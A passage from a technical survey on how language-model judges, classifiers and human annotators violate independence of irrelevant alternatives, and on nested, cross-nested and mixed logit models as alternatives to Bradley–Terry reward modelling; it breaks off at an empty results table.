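For large $n$, adding two options roughly doubles this number. Ten responses to one prompt form 1,013 sets of two or more. The theorem leaves out a constant factor, so a developer cannot use it to calculate how many annotators to hire.

The proof starts from a population that picks every option equally often, then adds small deviations that run in cycles. For example, people might slightly prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so that each option still wins half of its comparisons. Because each cycle could run in either direction, one choice from each cycle provides no evidence of the deviations. A test needs several choices from the same cycle, which are rare when there are very many cycles.

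An efficient test is more plausible if a researcher only needs to test certain sets. When the data contain only pairs, where violations take the form of cycles, the minimum sample size grows in proportion to $n/\delta^2$. This growth rate allows for an efficient test but does not prove that one exists.

Testing only for certain kinds of violation also reduces the amount of data needed. *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* compares the logit model with the model in which each option can raise or lower the score of each other option. The test rejects IIA if the more flexible model fits better than chance would allow. In simulations, a test at the 5% level rejected IIA slightly less than 5% of the time when it was true, and nearly always when it was false, even with medium-sized datasets. The same test with the universal logit model rejected IIA far too often when it was true,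 because that model has so many parameters that it can fit a lot of noise.

### The Jev study

Because language models label so much preference data, it matters whether their own choices satisfy IIA. Testing them is cheap. Rajput and colleagues made 299,463 calls to Jev, a classifier that TypeSafe runs online, for a few dollars. A user sends Jev a text, a question and a list of options, and Jev returns a probability for each option. The researchers registered their hypotheses and fixed the test items and analysis code before taking any measurements.

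The texts were 2,000 customer requests, drawn from a banking dataset and a more general one, and 500 news articles. For each text, A was the correct label and B was the wrong label that Jev had ranked highest in a preliminary run. The researchers added a third option: a label from an unrelated field, a random label, a label similar to A, a label similar to B, or a paraphrase of B. They measured shifts on the 647 texts where A and B had each received at least 5% in the preliminary run.

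Every kind of added option shifted the odds. For the customer requests, the root-mean-square systematic shift ranged from 0.20 nats (a factor of about 1.22 in the odds) for unrelated and random labels to 0.52 nats (a factor of about 1.68) for paraphrases. The noise in the same comparisons was 0.15 to 0.17 nats.

A label similar to B moved the odds towards A by an average of 0.10 nats when it came last in the list, and by 0.18 when it came first. This is a similarity effect, since an attraction effect would have moved the odds towards B. A label similar to A had no detectable average effect when it came last.

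The paraphrase gave a result between the two theories. The table compares Jev's average probabilities with the predictions for an exact copy of B.

| | A, correct label | B, wrong label | Paraphrase of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the paraphrase | 65.6% | 34.4% | |
| Luce's prediction | 48.8% | 25.6% | 25.6% |
| Prediction of elimination by aspects | 65.6% | 17.2% | 17.2% |
| Jev | 64.0% | 23.6% | 12.4% |

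When a paraphrase of B was added, A kept almost all of its probability, but the paraphrase received only about a third of the probability that went to the two wordings of B. The odds of A over B rose by 0.365 nats, about half of the 0.69 nats that elimination by aspects predicts for an exact copy. This increase violates Luce's axiom regardless of how Jev rates the paraphrase. It does not rule out elimination by aspects, which gives the same average probabilities if the two wordings share about 86% of B's weight and the paraphrase has less weight of its own than B does.

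The results for unrelated labels are harder to reconcile with either theory. These labels received at most about 0.1% of the probability. In any random utility model with a fixed distribution, a new option can take no more probability from A or B than it receives, so these labels should barely change the odds between A and B. Yet they typically shifted the log odds by 0.20 to 0.23 nats. Rajput and colleagues infer that Jev processes the whole list together, so each option's score depends on the others. They did not directly test whether adding an option can raise another's probability.

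The distortion grew with the length of the list. When the lists were padded with labels from unrelated fields, the typical shift was 0.26 nats for four options, 0.68 for 32 and 1.02 for 255. This padding tended to lower the odds of the correct label, and accuracy fell from 85.3% with two options to 81.4% with 255. When the padding came from the same field, the shift at 255 options was 0.80 nats and accuracy was 83.9%, though there were too few same-field labels to fill the longest lists. Adding unrelated questions to the same call had no measurable effect.

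Two other models help explain the shifts. Kev-4B scores each option separately, as a reward model does, and its odds typically moved by only 0.01 to 0.03 nats when an option was added. The odds of a Qwen model that had all the options in its prompt moved by 0.70 to 1.10 nats, much more than Jev's.

The researchers also asked Jev a separate yes/no question about each option. The ratio between the scores typically changed by less than 0.02 nats when they added options. But picking the option with the highest score was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than letting Jev choose from the list. With 128 options, accuracy was 69.3% using separate questions and 84.9% using the list. Seeing the alternatives seems to help Jev distinguish between labels that are each plausible by themselves.

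The violations matter little to users who only need an answer. Adding one option that was not a paraphrase changed Jev's top choice in 5% to 6% of all banking requests and left overall accuracy almost unchanged. The violations matter more to users who compare probabilities from different lists, because a shift of 0.3 nats can turn 70% into about 63% or 76%.

The study tests classification, not judgments of answer quality. Each text has a correct label, and each option is only a few words long. A judge of responses compares longer texts, often with no correct answer to choose, so the shifts there may differ in size from Jev's. Jev's shifts were also measured on one version of one model, using only the roughly one quarter of texts where it was least certain.

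### Portfolios and job candidates

Some choices have no correct answer but are still easy to describe exactly. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between portfolios with stated expected returns and risks. They then added a third portfolio with a lower return and higher risk than either of the others. They corrected for position and turned the resulting shift into an index,

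$$\frac{2}{1+\exp|\Delta L|},$$

which equals 1 if the odds do not change. The average index ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B. In a single comparison, these values would mean that the odds changed by factors of about 1.2 and 15.

Eleven of the twelve models Buchanan and Foster tested scored lower on reflexivity than on IIA, although they call IIA the weakest of their six conditions. Reflexivity requires a model to choose evenly between two identical portfolios, and most models strongly favoured one position. The models did far better on the remaining conditions. All twelve preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and their preferences seldom formed cycles.

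The index also makes decisive models look worse. If two models' log-odds both change by a tenth, the model with the larger log-odds gets the lower score. The three models that responded least to differences in return and risk had three of the four highest scores. The study is therefore more reliable as evidence that dominated options change these models' odds than as a ranking of the models. According to Buchanan and Foster, a model's preference order was fairly stable, so the shifts would change its decisions mainly when it found two portfolios almost equally attractive.

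An earlier experiment, Valkanova and Yordanov's *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024), found an attraction effect when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 acted as recruiters for six occupations. In one example, a nurse with three years of experience in clinical decision-making and six in patient care competes with a nurse who has six and three. The decoy has two and five, so it is worse than the first nurse on both counts but has more patient care experience than the second.

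In results averaged over all six orders of the candidates, adding the decoy made the candidate who dominated it more likely to be chosen for every occupation with GPT-3.5 and for five of the six with GPT-4. For the sixth, mechanical engineer, the effect appeared when the decoy was changed so that its degree matched the better candidate's. Warning the models about decoys did not remove the effect. Because adding an option raised the candidate's share, no random utility model with a fixed distribution of utilities can account for the result.

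This need not conflict with the similarity effect in Jev, because the decoy candidate is plainly worse on numbers the model can compare directly, while a label similar to B is not a worse version of B. People, too, show the attraction effect mainly when numbers describe the options. GPT-4 also showed signs of a compromise effect, favouring candidates with balanced experience.

### Language models as judges of responses

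The test closest to ordinary preference labelling is in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026). Eight language models answered 200 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on anonymous responses. Four other models then made 138,400 judgments on sets of two or three answers. Some sets contained answers from two closely related models, such as Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B.

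The main test compares two sets of three answers, each with one answer from a model $S$ and one from an unrelated model $T$. The third answer comes from a relative of $S$ in one set and from an unrelated model of about the same strength in the other. If judges treat the relatives' answers as substitutes, the odds of $T$ over $S$ should be higher in the set with the relative, because some judges who would have chosen $S$ will choose the relative instead.

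When the researchers pooled the choices over all prompts, the log-odds were higher by 0.10 nats, with a 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.16. All four judges shifted in this direction. But related models tend to do well on the same prompts, which can shift the pooled log-odds even if judges satisfy IIA on every prompt. Similarly, the combined choices of two groups of annotators can violate IIA even if each group satisfies it. Within prompts, the average shift was only 0.03 nats, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.09, though two judges still showed a clear shift of 0.12 nats each.

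The within-prompt result matters more for reward models, which compare responses to the same prompt. It is weak evidence of a violation, but the test is also mild, since two related models can give quite different answers. Paraphrases of one answer might produce a larger shift.

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) used responses from UltraFeedback, a real preference dataset. They asked Llama 3 models to rank responses A and B together with a third, then replaced the third response and had the models rank them again. The table shows how often the order of A and B reversed.

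| Judge | Third response listed last | Third response listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.1% | 13.5% |

Tripathi and colleagues do not report how often the same judges reverse their order when nothing changes, so some of these reversals may be noise.

Such reversals may occur partly because judges choose their criteria after seeing the answers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that judges' standards shift from one pair of answers to another. Having the judge write down its criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair made its judgments substantially more consistent.

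### Pairs, lists and separate scores

Developers who use language models as judges can show them responses one at a time, in pairs or in a longer list. Comparing ten responses in pairs takes 45 judgments, or 90 if each pair is shown in both orders, while a list takes one call for each order. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that a list also gives the judge the most context. But if the judge's odds of choosing one response over another depend on what else is in the list, the results may not match those from pairs.

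There is little evidence on whether adding other responses to a list changes how judges compare two responses. Testing this directly requires the same judges to compare the same two responses alone and then within a longer list. Bakshi and colleagues collected judgments of both pairs and sets of three, but their main test, like that of Tripathi and colleagues, compares sets of the same size. The Jev study makes the required comparison, but with labels instead of responses.

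Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the losing response in each of many pairs to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, without changing its facts. Judges who saw both responses changed their preference in about 35% of cases, compared with only about 9% when they scored each response separately on a seven-point scale. Separate scores may be more stable partly because they often tie. On another set of responses, designed to be equally good at following instructions, separate scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases, while judges who compared pairs declared a tie in only 2% to 7%.

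A score given to each response separately can't depend on the other responses, so it satisfies IIA by construction, as do Jev's yes/no questions. Whether separate scoring reduces accuracy probably depends on the task. In the tests by Tripathi and colleagues, separate scoring was more accurate when the worse response had an assertive tone, but Jev was more accurate when shown all the options.

### Human ratings and votes

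Human annotators provide even less direct evidence. Bakshi and colleagues reanalysed PRISM, in which 1,396 people rated two to four answers on one screen. A person who rated one answer unusually highly tended to do the same for answers from related models. The correlation was 0.50 for two versions of one model and 0.14 for unrelated models. Such shared tastes should produce a similarity effect, but people's choices showed a clear effect only for Claude 2.0 and 2.1 (a shift of 0.40 nats, interval 0.08 to 0.69).

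Chatbot Arena has far more votes, but each compares only two responses, so they can test the product rule but not IIA itself. In 1.8 million votes, Bakshi and colleagues found that results between related models were more one-sided than the models' Bradley–Terry scores imply. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, compared with the 60.3% implied by their results against other models.

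One test for violations uses a factor that multiplies the score gap between related models. The factor was 1.37 for versions of one model, 1.26 for different sizes and 1.12 for other models from the same company. A factor of 1.37 turns a predicted 70% win rate into 76%. The factor for versions of one model falls to 1.19 if each tie counts as half a win, since related models also tie more often. Newer votes from 2025 gave similar but less certain results.

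A likely explanation is that people disagree less about two models with many shared features, because tastes for those features affect both equally and cancel out. Correcting for this hardly changes the leaderboard, since about 89% of votes are between unrelated models.

Reward models often learn from pairs of answers sampled from the same policy, which are likely to be even more alike than answers from related models. Bakshi and colleagues looked for the same pattern in an older dataset of human preferences between summaries. For pairs from a single policy, the factor was 1.17 (interval 1.08 to 1.24), but the training portion alone did not show the effect.

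## Nested logit: grouping similar responses

Nested logit keeps a simple formula for choice probabilities but lets similar options compete more closely with each other than with the rest. The researcher sorts the options into groups, or nests, and the random parts of utility are correlated within each nest.

Travel forecasters developed the nested logit model in the 1970s to predict who would use a new bus or rail service. An ordinary logit model predicts that the new service will take the same proportion of passengers from cars as from existing buses. Aboutaleb, Ben-Akiva and Jaillet (2020), in *Learning Structure in Nested Logit Models*, trace the nested model to Ben-Akiva's 1973 MIT doctoral thesis, *Structure of passenger travel demand models*. McFadden applied the same idea to housing in *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location* (1978). Homes in one community share features that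 the researcher does not observe, so a buyer who likes one home will probably like others nearby.

McFadden reports that an earlier version summarized the appeal of each group badly, and credits Ben-Akiva with the correct definition. Williams arrived at the formula independently, as did Daly and Zachary, who also proved that it is consistent with people choosing the option with the highest random utility.

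### The two-stage formula

For each nest $N$ with members in the choice set $S$, let

$$W_N = \sum_{y \in N \cap S} \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\lambda_N}\right).$$

The probability of choosing a response is the probability of choosing its nest times the probability of choosing it within the nest:

$$P(y \mid S) = \frac{W_N^{\lambda_N}}{\sum_M W_M^{\lambda_M}} \times \frac{\exp\big(r(x,y)/\lambda_N\big)}{W_N}.$$

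The logarithm of $W_N$ is the inclusive value of the nest. Multiplied by $\lambda_N$, it gives the average utility of the best response in the nest, up to a constant, as *Logit models relaxing the iid hypothesis* explains. The formula also describes an annotator who compares all the responses at once instead of thinking in two stages, if the responses' utilities are correlated in the way the model assumes.

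The dissimilarity parameter $\lambda_N$ controls that correlation. When every $\lambda$ is 1, the model is an ordinary logit. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, the members of a nest become perfect substitutes, and the nest counts only as much as its best member. By the covariance formula that Aboutaleb and colleagues give, two responses in the same nest have a correlation of $1-\lambda^2$. (McFadden's paper equates the correlation with $1-\lambda$, which is right only at the two extremes.)

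In the example with "dog", "cat" and "feline", let all three rewards be zero and put the two cat answers in one nest. That nest has $W = 2$, and "dog" alone has $W = 1$, so

$$P(\text{dog}) = \frac{1}{1+2^{\lambda}}.$$

| λ | Correlation between "cat" and "feline" | Share of "dog" | Odds of "dog" over "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.333 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.373 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.414 | 1.41 |
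| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.483 | 1.87 |
| near 0 | near 1 | near 0.5 | near 2 |

Bierlaire's *Nested logit* derives the same curve for a car and two buses. Correlated normal utilities also give close shares, with "dog" at 0.420 when the correlation is 0.75. A second wording adds $\lambda \log 2$ to the value of the cat nest. That is 0.69 in the ordinary logit model, 0.35 when $\lambda$ is 0.5, and almost nothing when $\lambda$ is near 0.

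### Values of λ above 1

If every $\lambda$ is above 0 and at most 1, nested logit is a random utility model for any rewards, so it cannot produce an attraction effect. It also cannot produce negative correlations, such as those between a sarcastic answer and a solemn one.

When $\lambda$ is above 1, the model is a random utility model for some rewards but not for others. Suppose $\lambda$ is 2 and "dog" gets 90% of the choices against "cat". Adding "feline", which is as good as "cat" and in the same nest, would raise the share of "cat" from 10% to 15%. No random utility model with a fixed distribution allows this. Researchers sometimes estimate values above 1. *Behavioral Foundations of Nested Stochastic Choice and Nested Logit* (Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2021) cites a study of product bundles that found such a value, which suggests that the products in a nest made each other more attractive.

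### What happens in pairs

When the two responses in a pair come from different nests, $\lambda$ cancels and the Bradley–Terry formula applies. When they come from the same nest, the formula becomes

$$P(y_1 \text{ over } y_2) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\lambda}\right).$$

A small $\lambda$ makes comparisons between two responses in the same nest more one-sided, because the random part they share cancels out. Bakshi and colleagues found this pattern in Chatbot Arena votes, where they had to multiply the score gap between two versions of one model by 1.37. In a nested logit, that factor corresponds to a $\lambda$ of about 0.73.

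For sets of three equally good answers, the same $\lambda$ implies that replacing an unrelated answer with a relative of $S$ should raise the log-odds of $T$ over $S$ by $0.27 \times \log 2$, or 0.19 nats. Bakshi and colleagues measured only 0.10 nats with pooled data and 0.03 within prompts. But their data came from language model judges and the 1.37 came from human votes, so the mismatch is only weak evidence against the nested logit model.

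### Where IIA still holds

Within a nest, the odds between two responses are $\exp\big((r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))/\lambda\big)$ in every choice set, so IIA holds there. For responses in different nests, the odds depend on the other responses in those two nests but not on the responses in any third nest. Econometricians call this independence of irrelevant nests.

With $\lambda = 0.5$, adding "feline" raises the odds of "dog" over "cat" from 1 to 1.41. Then adding "hamster" in its own nest, with the same reward, lowers "dog" from 41% to 29% and "cat" from 29% to 21%, so the odds stay at 1.41.

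Kovach and Tserenjigmid show that these two properties alone do not imply the nested logit formula, because the properties also hold in a broader model in which the appeal of a nest can depend on its members in any way. For instance, a striking but poor option could draw attention to its nest, and people could then choose a better option from that nest. The broader model can therefore produce something like an attraction effect.

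Even the broader model is easy to contradict. Among any three options, either at least two share a nest or all three are in separate nests, and in both cases at least one pair must have the same odds with and without the third option. An experiment in which the odds for all three pairs shift when the third option is added would rule out every possible nesting.

### Overlapping nests

A response can resemble two others that don't resemble each other, as airline R does in the earlier example. R gets 3/4 of the travellers against either S or T alone, and 1/2 when all three are available. The odds of S over T are even with or without R, so the only nesting that fits puts S and T together, although they never compete. The fit also requires a $\lambda$ of 1.58.

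Cross-nested logit solves this by letting an option belong partly to several nests. Each option has weights that add up to 1, and it enters each nest with the value $\exp r$ multiplied by its weight there. Suppose R has a value of 2, split equally between a nest with S and a nest with T, and S and T each have a value of 1. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, the two nests become equally attractive and R gets half of each, so the shares are 1/2 for R and 1/4 each for S and T. Without T, in the same limit, R gets all of the second nest and half of the first, or 3/4. The model reproduces the example, and it could do the same for a response that answers both parts of a two-part question.

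McFadden's 1978 formula already allowed nests to overlap. Wen and Koppelman (2001), in *The Generalized Nested Logit Model*, developed a version in which each nest also has its own $\lambda$. But Kovach and Tserenjigmid prove that if the nests, weights and $\lambda$ are all unrestricted, a cross-nested logit can fit any positive choice probabilities. Any prediction it makes about a new choice set then comes from the restrictions the researcher puts on it.

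### A nested reward model for text

A developer could use nested logit without changing the reward network. The network would still read one response at a time and give it one number. Only the loss would change, to

$$-\frac{r(x,y)}{\lambda_N} + (1-\lambda_N)\log W_N + \log \sum_M W_M^{\lambda_M},$$

where $y$ is the response the annotator picked and $N$ is its nest. The developer needs the nests during this fit but not afterwards, because the policy trains on the individual rewards.

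Nested logit is also compatible with DPO. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward multiplies every $W_N^{\lambda_N}$ by $e^c$, so the choice probabilities stay the same. The intractable term $\beta \log Z(x)$ therefore cancels as before, and the scaled log-ratio between the policy and the reference model can replace the reward.

Nested logit requires sorting the responses to each prompt into nests. The simplest way is to cluster their embeddings, but annotators may value two responses differently even when their embeddings are similar. The *NoveltyBench* classifier, which predicts whether two responses are usefully different, is closer to what nested logit needs. But two responses with the same meaning can still appeal to different people because of their tone.

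The developer also has to estimate $\lambda$ across prompts, because most responses appear only once. The simplest choice is one shared value. A more flexible model could use a smaller $\lambda$ for tighter clusters, or use nests within nests, with one level for the idea and another for the wording. Aboutaleb and colleagues note that, with multiple levels, $\lambda$ cannot be larger in an inner nest than in the nest containing it.

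Finally, the data should include choices from sets of three or more responses. Pairs contain some information about $\lambda$, since comparisons within a nest are more one-sided than comparisons across nests with the same reward gap. But if each response appears in only one pair, a large reward gap with a $\lambda$ of 1 fits the data as well as a small gap with a small $\lambda$.

Nested logit addresses vote splitting within a choice set, but it would not solve the problem of duplicates in pairwise data. In the earlier pool of A, B, B′ and C, putting B and its exact copy B′ in one nest changes nothing. They tie with each other, and all the other pairs still follow the Bradley–Terry formula, so A still comes out slightly ahead of B. Weighting by similarity addresses this problem.

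### Fitting the shares 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4

In the population with 60% cat lovers, "cat" and "feline" each get 0.3 of the choices and "dog" gets 0.4. Let $a$ be the reward of each cat answer minus the reward of "dog". With the two cat answers in one nest, the model has to satisfy

$$\frac{e^{a}\,2^{\lambda}}{1+e^{a}\,2^{\lambda}} = 0.6, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a = \log 1.5 - \lambda \log 2.$$

| λ | Reward of "feline" minus reward of "dog" | Predicted share of "feline" against "dog" |
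|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.29 | 43% |
| 0.75 | −0.11 | 47% |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 51% |
| 0.25 | 0.23 | 56% |
| near 0 | near 0.41 | near 60% |

The majority's answers get the higher reward once $\lambda$ is below about 0.58, and the fit approaches the true 60% as $\lambda$ approaches 0. In the Oppenheimer example, with three informative answers and one concise one, any $\lambda$ below 0.77 gives the right order. The limit is higher because the majority is 70% instead of 60%. For a majority of a given size, more copies require a smaller $\lambda$. With three cat answers instead of two, $\lambda$ would have to be below 0.37.

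Every row of the table fits the three shares perfectly, so these data alone cannot determine which $\lambda$ is right. Statistical Horizons, a company that teaches statistics courses, makes the same point about nested logit with only three possible outcomes. The developer needs choice sets with different mixtures of responses. Suppose other annotators see "cat", "dog" and "puppy", and 60% of them pick "cat". If the two dog answers share a nest, then $a = \log 1.5 + \lambda \log 2$. The two equations agree only if $\lambda$ is 0, which gives the correct reward gap.

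Real tastes are less absolute, so nested logit only approximates them, though sometimes closely. In a milder version of this population, each annotator gives a value of 4 to answers of the preferred kind and 1 to the others. "Feline" then beats "dog" 56% of the time, and when "cat" is added, each of the three answers gets a third of the choices. Those figures imply a $\lambda$ of about 0.65. The fitted model predicts that "cat" gets 44.7% of the choices against "dog" and "puppy", close to the true figure of 44.4%. An ordinary logit model fitted to the pairs predicts 38.9%.

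### Learning the nests from choices

Researchers usually choose the nests by judgment. They may group cars by brand, body type or country of origin, and the estimates can change with the grouping. Trying every grouping soon becomes impractical, since even seven options can be grouped in 877 ways.

The method in *On the Relevance of Irrelevant Alternatives* builds the nests from tests of IIA. For each pair of options, it tests whether adding a third option changes the odds between them, then arranges the options in a tree consistent with the results.

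Aboutaleb and colleagues object that this method finds the tree before it estimates the utilities, although the right tree depends on what the utilities already include. If a reward model's utilities accounted for which annotators wanted short answers, two short answers might no longer need to share a nest. They therefore search for the tree and the utilities together with integer optimization. Their algorithm recovered the true tree from simulated choices, and they applied it to a Massachusetts travel survey.

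Kovach and Tserenjigmid find nests by comparing the log-odds of each pair of options across choice sets. In the population with 60% cat lovers, "cat" and "feline" are equally likely whether or not "dog" is an option. Adding "feline" changes the odds of "dog" over "cat" from 2:3 to 4:3, which raises the log-odds by 0.69. The method therefore groups "cat" with "feline". It leaves at most as many groupings to consider as there are options, and with enough data it finds the true nests if the choices follow Kovach and Tserenjigmid's broader nested model.

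All of these methods need the same options to appear in many different choice sets, which rarely happens with sampled text. Developers could instead apply them to kinds of response, such as concise or informative answers, and train a classifier to identify those kinds among responses to new prompts. The result would depend on how well the kinds generalize across prompts.

### The cost of wrong nests

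A wrong grouping can make predictions worse than no grouping. Suppose a clustering algorithm puts "cat" with "dog", perhaps because both are common words, and leaves "feline" alone. With a $\lambda$ of 0.5, the nested model fitted to the shares 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 predicts that "feline" would beat "dog" 36% of the time. The ordinary logit model predicts 43%, and the true figure is 60%. The nested model also predicts that "cat" would beat "feline" 60% of the time, although people like them equally.

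Grouping a correct solution with an incorrect one causes a different error. If annotators prefer the correct one 95% of the time, the log-odds are 2.94. A nest with $\lambda = 0.2$ reduces this to a reward gap of 0.59. With $\beta = 1$, the trained policy would raise the odds of the correct solution over the incorrect one by a factor of 1.8 instead of 19.

If each nest had its own $\lambda$ and plenty of data, an estimate near or above 1 could be a sign that its responses were grouped wrongly. A single $\lambda$ shared across thousands of prompts would hide the error, because the correctly grouped responses would keep the estimate low.

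Checking a nested reward model against its own assumptions is also not enough. Gerrits and Akkerman (2026) argue in *Why Customer Choice Models Matter* that pricing policies for home delivery can look better than they are when researchers evaluate them with the same choice model they used to design them. A better check would be to collect direct comparisons between responses from different nests and see whether the rewards predict them.

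### Estimation

Hensher and Greene defended nested logit in 1999 as relatively easy to estimate and to use in forecasts, although less restrictive models were already available. McFadden describes a two-step method that first fits the choices within nests, then uses the resulting inclusive values to fit the choice among nests. This saves computation but uses the data less efficiently than fitting everything at once.

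Estimating the utilities and the $\lambda$ parameters together is harder than fitting an ordinary logit model. If the utilities are linear in known features and every $\lambda$ is fixed, the log-likelihood is concave, so any local maximum is global. Estimating $\lambda$ too makes the log-likelihood non-concave, because $\lambda$ both divides the utilities and multiplies the inclusive values. Standard software can then stop at a poor solution without warning.

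*Globally Optimal Estimation of Nested Logit Models* (Pham and Mai, 2026) separates the two parts of the problem. Its algorithm divides the possible values of $\lambda$ into regions and calculates an upper limit on the likelihood in each. It discards regions whose limit is no higher than the best likelihood found so far and divides the rest further. The computing time can grow exponentially with the number of separate $\lambda$ parameters, but not with the number of observations or features.

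The algorithm found a solution within 1% of the best possible log-likelihood on all 240 samples from eight datasets about travel, shopping and household decisions. On one sample, three standard solvers all fell 4.3% short, even with five random starts each. The algorithm did worse on artificial data, reaching the 1% target within an hour for only 2% of the problems with four nests.

Pham and Mai also compared nested and ordinary logit models on held-out choices. The nested model predicted better in 154 of 160 cases and improved the log-likelihood by 8.2% on average. The comparison is fair because they selected the nests using only the training data. However, none of the datasets involves text.

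The guarantee would not cover a reward network that trains all its layers, because the likelihood of such a network is not concave even with a fixed $\lambda$. A developer who trained only the last layer and used one $\lambda$ for all prompts could search for it simply by fitting the model at, say, twenty values and keeping the best one.

### Use in language model training

Nobody appears to have published a reward model or a preference training method based on nested logit in 2025 or 2026. One reason may be a lack of suitable data, since most preference datasets contain only pairs. Tang and Feng's method for training on rankings could in principle use the nested formula, but they tested it only with logit and Mallows models.

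*Learning Correlated Reward Models*, by Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), is the closest work. They also regard IIA as a serious flaw in the models behind RLHF, and they cite Ben-Akiva's thesis as an early use of random utility in transport. They use a correlated probit model instead of sorting responses into nests, and they estimate the correlations from people's choices.

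## Mixed logit and correlated probit: estimating differences in taste

A developer who uses nested logit has to decide which responses are alike. Mixed logit and correlated probit instead estimate how annotators' tastes differ. If "cat" and "feline" appeal to the same annotators, these models treat the two answers as close substitutes without needing nests.

### Averaging over tastes

Mixed logit assumes that each annotator chooses by a logit model, but with personal weights on the features of the responses. The share of the population that picks $y$ is the average of their logit probabilities:

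$$P(y \mid S) = \int \frac{\exp\big(a \cdot z(x,y)\big)}{\sum_{y' \in S} \exp\big(a \cdot z(x,y')\big)}\, dG(a).$$

Here $z(x,y)$ is a list of features of the response, $a$ is the list of weights one annotator puts on them, and $G$ is the distribution of those weights across annotators. The model dates from two 1980 studies of the car market. *Forecasting new product penetration with flexible substitution patterns* (Brownstone and Train, 1999) describes it as a way to avoid IIA.

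In the pet example, suppose that half of the annotators are dog lovers and half are cat lovers, and that each group gives its own animal a reward $m$ higher than the other. The integral is then the average of two logit probabilities:

$$P(\text{dog}) = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{e^m}{e^m+2} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{1+2e^m}.$$

| $m$ | Share of "dog" among the three answers | Odds of "dog" over "cat" |
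|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.366 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 0.425 | 1.48 |
| 4 | 0.487 | 1.90 |

Any two of the answers split the vote evenly at every value of $m$. At $m = 2$, each annotator picks their favourite animal in 88% of mixed pairs, and "dog" already keeps most of the share it had when "cat" was the only alternative.

When tastes vary continuously, the integral rarely has a simple formula, so researchers estimate it by simulation. They start with a guess about $G$, such as a normal distribution with a certain mean and variance, and draw taste vectors from it. They compute the logit probability of the recorded choice for each draw and average the results. If three draws put the reward of "dog" at 2, 0 and −2 relative to the two cat answers, the probabilities of "dog" are 0.787, 0.333 and 0.063, and the simulated share is 0.395. Researchers then adjust the mean and variance to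 make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Using too few draws biases the result, because the fit uses the logarithm of the simulated probability, and simulation noise makes that logarithm too low on average.

If an annotator made several choices, the same taste vector has to apply to all of them. Researchers therefore multiply the probabilities of that annotator's choices within each draw before averaging across draws. This lets the model predict that someone who picked "cat" over "dog" is also likely to pick "feline" over "dog".

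### How much mixed logit can represent

McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, proved that mixed logit can approximate the choice probabilities of any random utility model as closely as one likes. The theorem requires that the features of options and people be bounded, that choice sets have a maximum size, that utility change continuously with its inputs, and that ties have probability zero. Options in the same set must also differ by at least some minimum amount, which is the same for all possible sets. The theorem therefore doesn't cover exact duplicates, although a developer can merge those beforehand.

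The proof approximates the true utility by a polynomial in the features, with random coefficients, and adds Gumbel noise, which makes the result a mixed logit. The noise is so small that it seldom changes which option is best. The theorem covers only random utility models, so it does not show that a mixed logit can reproduce the attraction effect.

The theorem also doesn't specify how many features or what distribution of tastes a good approximation needs, and the data may not determine that distribution. McFadden and Train point to simulations in which a few types of people were enough to capture complicated patterns.

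*Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (2026) shows that, for a fixed list of options, a mixed logit with given features can approximate every random utility model across choice sets if and only if no option's feature vector is a weighted sum of the others', with weights that add up to one and may be negative. Meeting this condition requires at least $n-1$ features for $n$ options.

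Suppose three responses have 100, 300 and 900 words, and length is the only feature. Half of the annotators rank them 300, 100, 900, and the other half rank them 900, 100, 300. Only the first half prefers 300 words to 100, so it would need a larger weight on length than the second half. But only the first half prefers 100 words to 900, so it would also need a smaller weight. No distribution of weights can reproduce this population, even if each response also has a fixed reward that everyone shares. Adding squared length as a second feature solves the problem.

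The condition is stricter than needed to handle duplicates, because it covers every conceivable population. One feature, whether the answer names a cat, is enough for the table above. That feature could not represent people who strongly prefer "feline" to "cat", but this population has none.

Real applications often do not meet the condition. In sales data on four DVDs described by two features, the paper found that a mixed logit could not closely approximate half of the possible preference rankings. Under any distribution of tastes, the model could not predict that large numbers of customers would switch between certain pairs of DVDs when one of the pair was out of stock. A reward model's embedding is less likely to have too few features, because it has far more dimensions than there are sampled responses per prompt. Estimating a distribution over so many dimensions is the harder problem.

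### A random preference strength

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, brought mixed logit to preference training by making one number random. In DPO, the constant $\beta$ multiplies the gap between the log-ratios of two responses, so it determines how sharply choices respond to that gap. MixDPO treats $\beta$ as a preference strength that varies from one judgment to the next, and minimizes

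$$-\log \mathbb{E}_{\beta \sim p}\big[\sigma(\beta\,\Delta)\big],$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap and $p$ is a distribution that the training learns along with the policy. One version uses a lognormal distribution and estimates the average from 16 draws at each update. The other uses a gamma distribution, for which the average has an exact expression that the program evaluates with a long series. Training took about 2% longer than DPO with the lognormal version and 10% longer with the gamma version.

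The experiments used two small models and three datasets: PRISM, the English part of Community Alignment, and Anthropic HH, an older collection of judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4-Turbo compared each trained model's responses with those of the same model before preference training, on 425 examples per dataset. The table gives win rates in percent.

| Dataset | Model | DPO | Lognormal | Gamma |
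|---|---|---|---|---|
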